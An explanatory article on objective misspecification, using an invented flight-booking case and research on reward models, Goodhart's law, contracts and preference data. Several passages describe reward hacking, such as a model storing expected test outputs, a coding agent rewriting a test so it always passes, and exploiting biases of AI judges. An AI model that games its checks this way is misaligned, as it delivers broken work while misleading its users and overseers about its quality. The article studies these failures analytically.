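# Objective misspecification: when an AI system optimises a low-dimensional proxy for what people want

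## Optimising part of what someone wants

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the objective an AI system optimises and the outcomes people want from it. People judge an outcome by many things, but they put only some of them into words or a training signal, and the system optimises only those. Economists, management scholars, philosophers and AI researchers have studied versions of this problem, mostly under different names.

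A small invented case shows how it arises. A traveller asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight that arrives by noon. The assistant searches and finds three candidates:

| | Price | Arrives | Departs | Route | Suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | £61 | 11:40 | 05:10 | 35-minute connection, separate tickets | not allowed |
| Flight B | £94 | 11:15 | 08:30 | direct | included |
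| Flight C | £79 | 09:25 | 06:40 | direct | £30 extra |

It books Flight A, which meets the request exactly. The traveller gets up at 3 a.m., leaves the suitcase at home and has 35 minutes to change planes. The two flights are on separate tickets, so the second airline owes the traveller nothing if the first flight is late. If the traveller had seen the whole table, they would have paid £33 more for Flight B.

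### The terms

The *full objective* is the standard by which a person would judge an outcome if they saw all of it, including what they never stated. This traveller's full objective ranks B first, C second and A last. It is an idealisation because it assumes the traveller would reach a settled verdict on seeing everything, but it does not assume that anyone could write the standard down. The philosopher Neth uses the same idealisation in *Against Proxy Optimization* and lets the standard be as complex as one likes, covering moral or aesthetic value as well as personal convenience.

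A *feature* is one aspect of an outcome that can matter to the full objective, such as the price, the hour of departure or the length of the connection. A *proxy* is the objective that a system receives or trains on in place of the full objective. Here the proxy is the lowest price among flights that land by noon, so it depends on two features, price and arrival time. The hour of departure, the connection and the suitcase are *unmentioned features* because they matter to the traveller but are not part of the proxy.

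*Misspecification* is any difference between the proxy and the full objective that changes which outcomes rank higher. Comparing prices in euros instead of pounds would change every number but not the ranking, so that difference would be harmless. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, uses the same test, under which a reward fails if it does not preserve the true objective's order of preference. The flight proxy fails about as badly as it could, because it ranks the flights A, C, B, the reverse of the traveller's order.

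*Optimisation pressure* is how far a search or training process moves outcomes towards high proxy scores. An assistant that checks one airline's website applies little pressure and will return the cheapest of four or five ordinary flights, probably a tolerable one. Given the same incomplete instruction, an assistant that combines every fare from every airport within 200 kilometres applies much more, and may find a £38 itinerary with a night on an airport bench. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, so the quality of the proxy matters more as capability grows.

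It can still be reasonable to use proxies. Schools measure test scores and people count steps because education and health are hard to measure. Neth grants that a proxy lets people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure. A traveller who had to list every preference before booking a trip would take too long to book it.

### The proxy as a shadow

The features of an outcome are like the dimensions of an object. The table above describes each flight along five of them, and a fuller description would need dozens, but the proxy includes only price and arrival time. Mathematicians call this kind of reduction a projection. A shadow is a familiar example, because it reduces a three-dimensional object to two dimensions. A ball, a coin lying flat and a tin can standing on end all cast the same round shadow under a lamp directly overhead, so someone who sees only the shadow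 cannot tell which object made it. Similarly, two flights with the same price and arrival time rank equally under the traveller's instruction, even if one of them leaves the evening before.

Wang and colleagues put this in symbols. Let *z* stand for all the features of a model's output. The true objective is some function of them, *r\** = *f*(*z*). Training relies on an evaluator, *e* = *C*(*z*), where *C* compresses the features into a single score, so many different values of *z* have the same *e*. In their example, a flawed evaluator may give exactly the same score to a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument. They call the wider account the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, and offer it as a way to organise a large literature rather than as an established result.

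The comparison with shadows leaves one thing out. Casting a shadow does nothing to the object, whereas an optimiser chooses or shapes the object for the sake of the shadow. Pay someone by the width of the round shadow they can produce and they will probably bring a cardboard disc, because a disc is much easier to make than a ball of the same width. (A proxy can also mislead without dropping any feature, for instance by trading price against comfort at the wrong rate.)

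### Where a language model's objective comes from

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to make it useful, which adds two main kinds of objective. Users supply another objective when they type a request.

The older method starts from human comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. In the usual form of the second step, raters look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it. The common fitting rule,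 the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

A one-point lead predicts that raters will choose *a* about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting adjusts the network so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

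A rater's mark records which answer won but not why, so one number combines accuracy, tone, length and flattery. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". *Alignment via Generalization* treats the data as part of the proxy too, alongside the formula that training minimises. A reward model fitted to short factual questions, for example, may score long legal drafts inaccurately. Some developers replace the human raters with AI judges, which is cheaper at scale. Wang and colleagues argue that the target then becomes a compression of another model's approximation of human values.

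A *verifiable reward* is a training signal from an automatic check, such as a test suite that runs the model's code or a known answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert describes training on such rewards as the newest type of post-training, the stage that follows text prediction. The check is less vague than a reward model because it applies the same rule every time and ignores a confident tone, but it measures only a narrow part of what people want. Suppose that five tests check a sorting function, and the model writes a program that stores the five expected outputs and prints them. The program scores five out of five, as a real sorting function would. The reward doesn't depend on whether the code is readable, secure or able to sort a sixth list. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a count of passed unit tests (small automatic checks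 on pieces of code) as one example of a reward that a designer might specify by hand for a coding agent. In mathematics, a check on the final answer ignores the steps, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a sound proof.

After training, the user's prompt supplies the objective for the task at hand, as in the flight case. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) treats this as the same defect as a bad training reward. The task description doesn't fully specify what the user intends, and the cheapest plan that fits the literal wording is one the user would have refused. A prompt differs from a reward in that the model isn't trained on that particular prompt, and its response depends on everything that earlier training built in. A good current assistant would quite possibly ask about luggage, or at least warn about the 35-minute connection.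 But the ability to fill in such gaps also comes from training, so it depends on reward models and automatic checks that are themselves incomplete.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for his work on monetary policy in the 1970s. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy score but fails to meet the full objective.

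*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates Goodhart's law with a campaign in colonial Hanoi. In 1902 French officials, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for each dead rat and later for each rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the income. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

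The people of Hanoi knew what they were doing, but an AI system need not have any comparable intention. John and colleagues point to machine learning research in which the proxy and the goal diverge simply because something optimises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues write that most of the reward hacking in the earlier literature is benign and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective, but they argue that this may not last once systems become far more capable.

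### Origins of the idea

AI researchers most often illustrate this problem with the Greek myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with the myth and describes the wish as an incomplete representation of what Midas wanted. He did want gold, but he also wanted edible food, which his wish left out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, gives the example of a household robot that is told to make a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

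Management researchers found the same problem when studying pay and promotion. The title of Steven Kerr's 1975 essay, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (reprinted in updated form as Kerr, 1995), nearly defines it. Kerr's premise is that most organisms, including people, find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that some conditions oblige them to reward one while hoping for the other. On that view, a narrow reward can be a deliberate choice made with full knowledge of what it omits, unlike the request of the traveller who asked for a cheap flight.

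The version that bears most directly on AI comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was replying in the online magazine Edge to the technologist Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions for a badly specified objective, rather than about machines becoming conscious. He described a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. In the passage that Neth quotes, such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

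The flight example is consistent with Russell's remark, since *n* is at least five, *k* is two, and the traveller ended up with a 5:10 a.m. departure. But the example was invented to fit the claim, so it isn't evidence for it, and Russell's short comment contains no proof. We still need to show whether leaving out a feature pushes it to an extreme, and under what conditions.

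## Why people cannot state everything they care about

Adding "and I have a suitcase" to the instruction would have put the traveller on Flight B, because Flight A doesn't take suitcases and the fee brings Flight C to £109. That addition is enough for this table, but on another day the cheapest flight that takes a suitcase might involve two nights in transit, and the traveller would need a longer instruction.

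An instruction that never failed would have to contain the full objective, and people face four obstacles to writing that down. Listing every feature takes more effort than it is worth. People hold some standards without noticing them until somebody breaks one. They form some preferences only when they have to choose, and they may have no fixed rate at which they would exchange one value for another. The first two obstacles keep people from writing down an objective that already exists, but the last two mean that part of it may not exist in advance.

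### Contracts have the same gaps

Economists and legal scholars have studied incomplete instructions for decades, because most contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat an AI system's reward function as analogous to a contract with a human agent. The ideal in economic theory is a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall well short of this ideal. The paper gives the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the order doesn't state these exceptions.

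They match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards:

| Why a contract has a gap | Counterpart in an AI reward |
|---|---|
| The parties did not think of a circumstance | The designer did not foresee a side effect |
| Working out and drafting a clause costs too much | Engineering the extra term costs too much |
| No court could observe or verify the fact | No known training method can implement the term |
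| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |
| One party stays silent to gain an advantage | The designer withholds information from the system on purpose, or an advanced system withholds it from the designer |

Specifying a preference for every possible outcome takes rapidly more work as the number of features grows. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and a drafter can't always consider the features one at a time, because they interact. For example, a 5 a.m. departure matters less to someone staying at the airport hotel. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for it instead of treating it as a mistake.

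They acknowledge a weak point in the analogy. A human agent has their own interests and needs an incentive to serve someone else's, whereas an AI system gets its goal from the designer. They reply that the conflict returns as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, because the system then scores well on its own reward while leaving the designer worse off.

### Implied terms and tacit standards

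Human agents cope with incomplete contracts because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016). A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and has trained in a room without obstacles. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot ignores it.

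A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with no mention of vases, would walk round the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by implied terms, the obligations that courts and custom read into an agreement. If the worker broke the vase, the employer could charge them for it or dismiss them, other employers might hear about it, and the worker would probably feel ashamed anyway. If it is unclear what the agreement implies, either side can consult a lawyer or go to court.

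Many such obligations are tacit. Nobody tells a removal worker not to read the letters in the desk, and most customers wouldn't think of the rule until they caught someone breaking it, so asking them to list their rules beforehand would miss it. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) traces a related point to Aristotle, who thought nobody could list in advance every consideration that might bear on a goal. People therefore need practical judgement in particular cases.

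A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" wouldn't replace that judgement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the example to show why. In one version, the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make recovery less likely.

On this account, the robot lacks the worker's ability to predict what a community would condemn, and it faces no penalty for doing those things. Fines and a bad reputation are hard to transfer to a machine, so in 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested an analogue of guilt, a loss that the system incurs whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, and a current one could easily predict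 that people mind about broken vases, but whether that prediction changes what the model does still depends on its training.

### Why watching people is not enough

If people can't state their standards, a machine might infer them from behaviour. The traveller's past bookings could show, for instance, that they never choose a 5 a.m. departure. The general method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it.

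The difficulty is that people make mistakes. What someone does depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer has only the behaviour to go on. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this formally. Let π be a person's policy, meaning what they do in every situation. Let *R* be their reward function, which represents what they want, and let *p* be their planner, the process (biases included) that turns wants into actions. Then:

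*p*(*R*) = π

The observer knows π and has to find both *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, as they say themselves: take the planner that produces π regardless of *R*. Suppose that the traveller always books the 8:30 flight. Here are three explanations:

- The traveller wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
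- The traveller wants the opposite, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.
- The traveller wants nothing at all, and books the 8:30 flight mechanically.

All three fit every booking, and more bookings won't separate them, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Normally a scientist would choose the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain about as much information as the behaviour itself, and the three above contain hardly any more. A believable account of a person is longer, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward in that believable account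 adds almost nothing to its length, yet it describes someone with opposite wants who behaves identically. (This part is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.)

An earlier theorem can be used to show that an observer who assumes nothing about a person's rationality can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the maximum possible loss.

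People infer each other's wants every day, so inference must be possible despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people manage it because they share normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation would supply. Training on human comparisons already includes one such assumption, because the Bradley–Terry rule treats raters as people who pick the better answer with some random error. If raters systematically favour confident wrong answers because they can't check them, the fitted reward model will give those answers high scores, as if they were what people want.

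### Values without an exchange rate

A machine with perfect data and the right assumptions would still need the full objective to rank the outcomes, and Chang denies that values always allow a ranking. On the usual view, if two options are comparable, the first is better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. Chang adds a fourth possibility, that they are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value but so different in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal.

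Her main test uses a small improvement. Someone can't decide whether to give to Oxfam or to the Against Malaria Foundation, and judges neither better. If the two were equally good, any definite improvement to one should make it the better choice. But if the malaria charity could provide 100 extra mosquito nets with the same donation and the choice remained just as hard, the original options weren't equally good.

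The same reasoning applies to a function *u* that gives every option a score. If neither A nor B is better, then *u*(A) = *u*(B). If A+ is a slightly improved A, then *u*(A+) > *u*(A), so *u*(A+) > *u*(B). If someone thinks that neither A nor B is better, and that A+ is better than A but not better than B, no single scale can represent their values.

Chang uses a choice between two cups of tea to argue that the donor's difficulty involves more than missing information. Each drinker is the authority on which tea tastes better to them right now, yet can find that neither does, and that a slight improvement in one doesn't change this. Chang also argues that the difficulty doesn't arise because "better" is vague. People can settle a vague case by stipulation, as when they decide whether some odd vehicle counts as a bus, but Chang points out that nobody should settle whether a child goes into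 foster care by tossing a coin between definitions of the child's best interests.

Neither reply is conclusive. Judgements of taste are noisy, so a drinker may fail to notice that the improved tea is now the better drink, and respect for the child might explain an objection to tossing a coin. But these cases are a problem for a reward model whichever view of them is right. If raters split evenly between two answers, the model gives both the same score, so it predicts that an improved version that easily beats the original will beat the rival just as easily. If the answers are on a par, the improved version might win almost every vote against the original and still split the votes with the rival.

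### Preferences formed by choosing

Chang also thinks people can create value by committing to one of two options that are on a par. In her example, a hiring committee has two leading candidates. Arun is highly productive, while Bing is more creative and better in a team. The committee commits to productivity, and from then on productivity counts for more in the firm's hiring. Before the meeting, the firm had no set trade-off between productivity and creativity that anyone could have written down. Chang holds that even a perfect prediction of the commitment couldn't replace it. If a machine gave productivity more weight without an actual commitment from the committee, it would misjudge later candidates.

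Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach a similar conclusion from the study of social norms. They argue that when a group cares about an action, a person's preference about it results from working out how the group would respond and choosing accordingly, so the preference is "not a primitive of choice". On this view, a list of someone's preferences would go out of date as their community's attitudes changed.

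Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use several of these difficulties to argue that misspecification is inevitable. A training algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, but human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit, so nobody can write that function out in full. Learning it from human ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the reward model's finite size, its finite training sample and the end of training before it reaches the best possible fit each add error.

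They add that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function. Experiments have found that people systematically violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions under which a person's choices amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. People also disagree with one another about what truthfulness or ethical behaviour requires.

The argument strongly supports the conclusion that a proxy and a full objective will differ somewhere. This conclusion is fairly weak, since the difference might affect only outcomes that no system will ever reach. The argument's parts are also in some tension, because if a person has no coherent utility function, the proxy has no exact target to miss. The objection must then be that the proxy imposes a ranking where the person has none.

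### How many dimensions appear in preference data

All this assumes that people judge outcomes by many features. Researchers can partly test this assumption by counting how many separate dimensions they need to predict which of two answers a rater chose.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 550,000 comparisons between answers, some labelled by people and some by a GPT model. A language model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers (2,048 in a small model they used). For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can act as a simple reward model.

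For that small model, the first direction was about as accurate overall as a conventional single score trained on the same data (73.5% against 73.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models). On narrower qualities, the single score was much less accurate than the best of the top 100 directions, with 69% against 96% on humour, and 51%, barely better than guessing, against 80% on user-friendliness. Most of the strong directions came before the fortieth, and using more than 100 brought little gain.

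Picking the best of 100 directions on the same test used to measure its accuracy inflates the result. Luo and colleagues also tried a fairer method, using only five examples of each quality to weight the directions. Average accuracy on the narrower qualities rose from 71% to 90%. But random directions weighted in the same way reached 85%, so most of the improvement came from having many adjustable scores and less from finding the right ones. They did not inspect the thousands of directions by hand, so the later ones could be noise or subtle things that people care about.

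In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for dimensions that a person can understand. They took seven preference datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each item using only a few features from a larger set. A language model then described the features in words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request".

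Thirty-two features per dataset were enough, since larger sets were more repetitive and predicted hardly any better. About four features were active in any one pair. The features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. On average, they captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) similarly compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles.

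One of the seven datasets includes raters' own explanations, which give a rough idea of how well people can say what influenced them. Movva and colleagues found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair being compared, while 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive features. So raters can often name something relevant. About two in five explanations matched none of the active features, probably in part because some were careless or very short.

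### Few dimensions in a dataset, many things that matter

These numbers suggest that a few dozen dimensions, perhaps fewer, cover most of what anyone can predict from current preference data. This does not show that people care about only a few dozen things.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two answers being compared differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, or both take a traditional one, the ratings can't show which view people prefer. Raters in two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came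 from one model instructed to write four answers with diverse values, and they differed much more in content. Because of these differences in the answers, the two datasets measured different preferences.

The flight search has the same limitation. The traveller would rank a flight without a qualified pilot last, but every flight in the search had one, so even 10,000 bookings from it would not reveal that preference. Principal component analysis would give the preference no component, because it finds directions of variation and this feature never varies.

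Even when a feature does vary, its weight can mislead. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability cut an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model could apply the same penalty to questions where sustainability matters. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit but lower it in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants, so one fixed weight for humour would be wrong for at least one of them.

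### The bottleneck argument

Some alignment researchers argue that human values are learnable only because they pass through a low-dimensional bottleneck. The world varies in an enormous number of ways, but in their view evolution gave the brain a limited set of internal signals for steering behaviour, such as hunger, pain and the pleasure of approval, and everything a person cares about has to act through them. This compression loses information, which would roughly explain why people make inconsistent choices.

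The argument draws on a result that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 about learning from demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features, a learner can do almost as well as the demonstrator after seeing *m* demonstrations, where

*m* ≥ 2*k* · ln(2*k*/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ is the weight on the future, with values near 1 for a long view. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for ten, roughly 177 times fewer.

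The formula gives a sufficient number but doesn't show that a learner would fail with fewer, so the 21 billion figure doesn't establish that complex values are unlearnable. A narrow set of innate signals also doesn't make the resulting values simple, because people acquire their values from a lifetime of experience and culture too. A wine critic's score is a single number, but nobody could learn to taste wine as the critic does from the score alone. Low dimensionality doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either, since a reward function and its opposite have the same number of dimensions.

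The theorem assumes that the learner starts with a known list of *k* features that includes everything the reward depends on. A traveller who never thought to mention the suitcase can't supply that list, and the learner can't work out what belongs on it just from knowing that *k* is small.

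## How a proxy loses information

Suppose that someone did have a complete list of the features that matter. An outcome is then a list of values *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ), one for each feature, and the full objective gives it a value *U*(*z*). A subset proxy depends on only *k* of those features. It discards the rest and turns what is left into a score:

(*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) → (*z*₁, …, *z*ₖ) → *P*(*z*)

The left-hand arrow is the projection and the right-hand arrow is the scoring rule. Either can merge outcomes that differ. In the flight case, projection removes the hour of departure, the route and the suitcase. The scoring rule then merges more flights, since a £94 flight that lands at 07:00 scores the same as one that lands at 11:59. Maximising *P* gives no reason to choose between outcomes with the same score.

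Merging does no harm if the members of each class are equally good. In that case *U* depends on the outcome only through *P*, and some function *h* connects them:

*U*(*z*) = *h*(*P*(*z*))

If *U* varies within a class, the proxy omits at most the difference in *U* between the best and worst feasible members of that class. This difference depends on circumstances as well as on the proxy. If every airline on the route took suitcases, a proxy that left out the suitcase would leave the traveller no worse off.

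A proxy can keep all the information that matters and still put outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose comfort in a room depends only on temperature, and someone sets the heating to make the room as hot as possible. Comfort can be worked out from the temperature, so *h* exists, but *h* rises until about 21 °C and then falls. Maximising *P* is safe whatever outcomes are feasible only if *h* never falls as *P* rises.

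### One number can depend on every feature

The number of values a reward outputs does not determine how many features it depends on. A reward model outputs one number, but it calculates that number from the whole prompt and answer, so anything in the text can affect it. *U* is also one number, and by definition it depends on every feature. A marking sheet with separate scores for grammar, spelling, punctuation, layout and tone has five outputs, but none of them depends on whether the answer is true.

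Wang and colleagues blur this distinction when they attribute blind spots to reducing complex values to a single score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, builds on their account but adds that a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a task needs. In one of Wahi's examples, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, which is harmless because it leaves the ordering unchanged, as pricing the flights in euros would.

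A single score for each outcome can preserve the whole ranking of a finite set of outcomes if the ranking is complete and consistent. Complete means that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Consistent means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The scores come from sorting the outcomes from worst to best and numbering them in order, with ties given the same number. For the traveller's flights, the scores are A = 1, C = 2 and B = 3. These scores reflect the suitcase, the 05:10 departure and everything else behind the traveller's ranking.

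If the set of options is infinite, a ranking must meet a further condition to guarantee that numbers can represent it. Someone who always puts safety first, and uses comfort only to break ties, has a complete and consistent ranking. But if safety and comfort both vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers to the options can reproduce that ranking.

The rank numbers 1, 2 and 3 also can't show whether the traveller would accept a coin toss between Flights A and B instead of a certain seat on C. To predict that choice, the gaps between the numbers have to be right as well as the order. The numbers don't include the reasons for the ranking either, so if the traveller leaves the suitcase at home next time, nobody can work out the new ranking from the old scores.

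### When a single score must lose something

Given any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger. Scoring two options therefore always ranks one above the other or treats them as equal, even when they are on a par, meaning that the person neither ranks them nor considers them equal.

Averaging ratings across people also loses information, because it hides how much they disagree. Suppose that half of all users rate an answer 9 out of 10 and the other half rate it 1, while everyone rates another answer 5. Both average 5, so the score doesn't distinguish an answer that half the users hate from one that everyone finds passable. This happens even if the raters considered every relevant feature. A separate score for each group would preserve the difference.

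Sometimes a group has no consistent ranking for a score to preserve, even though each member does. In Condorcet's paradox, one rater ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three raters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair had a two-to-one majority.

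### Subset, tradeoff and correlated proxies

Neth classifies proxies by how their contents differ from the full objective's. The instruction to find the cheapest flight by noon is a subset proxy because it leaves out some of the features in the full objective.

A tradeoff proxy includes every feature but trades them off at the wrong rates. Flight C costs £109 with its suitcase fee, which is £15 more than Flight B, and it leaves and lands 1 hour 50 minutes earlier. Suppose an assistant considers every column in the table, but values each hour of earlier arrival at £20 and each hour of later departure at only £10. At those rates, C's earlier schedule is worth about £18 on balance, so the assistant books C. The traveller ranks B first, so the earlier schedule must be worth less than £15 to them.

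A correlated proxy measures something that usually goes along with the full objective but isn't part of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

In practice a reward often mixes real and spurious components. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes this as

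*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

where *q* is how acceptable an answer really is, *s* is a spurious feature that the preference data reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well aligned the reward is. The paper constructs a small case in which training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use a different classification. They built nine deliberately faulty rewards for agents in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and sorted them into three types. Each type has a nearest equivalent among the proxies above:

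| Type | What goes wrong | Traffic example | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The proxy has the same criteria with different relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which increases carbon emissions | Tradeoff proxy |
| Ontological | The proxy uses different criteria for the same concept | Average speed in place of commute time | Correlated proxy |
| Scope | The proxy measures only some places or times | Speed on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets | Subset proxy |

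The match is imperfect. One of the pandemic rewards counts health and economic costs but omits political cost, which makes it a subset proxy, yet Pan and colleagues class it as ontological. The right category depends partly on how the objective is described. The reward omits a feature if political cost is listed separately, but if the objective is "the public good", health and economic costs are a different way of measuring it. Similarly, measuring speed only on highways omits a feature if the list of features has separate entries for highways and local streets, but not if it has a single entry for speed.

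A proxy's type also doesn't determine whether it does harm. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. The more capable agents shot less but survived much longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so the two rewards agreed well.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The Proxy Compression Hypothesis starts from the compression operator *C*, which can give many different outputs the same score. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three interacting forces:

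- *Objective compression* creates blind spots, where true value falls while the score stays high.
- *Optimisation amplification* moves the model into those blind spots, because high scores are cheaper to get there. Padding an answer, for example, takes less than improving its reasoning.
- *Evaluator–policy co-adaptation* occurs as the model and its evaluator adjust to each other during training. Wang and colleagues think that this often stabilises the blind spots instead of removing them.

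They use the hypothesis to sort failures by what the model exploits. A model may exploit surface traits such as length and politeness, or reasoning steps that the score doesn't check. It may also exploit the biases of an AI judge, or its environment, as when a coding agent rewrites a test so it always passes.

Describing misspecification as a loss of information is useful for organising the subject, because it explains why similar failures appear under human raters, AI judges and automatic tests, which otherwise have little in common. It also explains why training harder against an unchanged evaluator can make a model worse. It is weaker as a causal theory, because every objective merges some outcomes. Even a perfect objective gives the same score to two equally good outcomes, so merging alone is not enough to predict failure. Wahi similarly points out that compression does not by itself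 prove that hacking must occur.

Equal scores aren't necessary for hacking either, as a calculation of Wahi's shows. It has five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability before selection | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The optimiser draws several outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With one draw, the average true reward is about 0.31. With eight draws, it peaks at about 0.68 because the optimiser usually selects c. With 1,000 draws, it falls to about 0.10 because the optimiser nearly always selects e. No two outputs share a score, so the proxy doesn't merge any of them. Instead, it ranks d and e wrongly, which is the same defect as in the overheated room.

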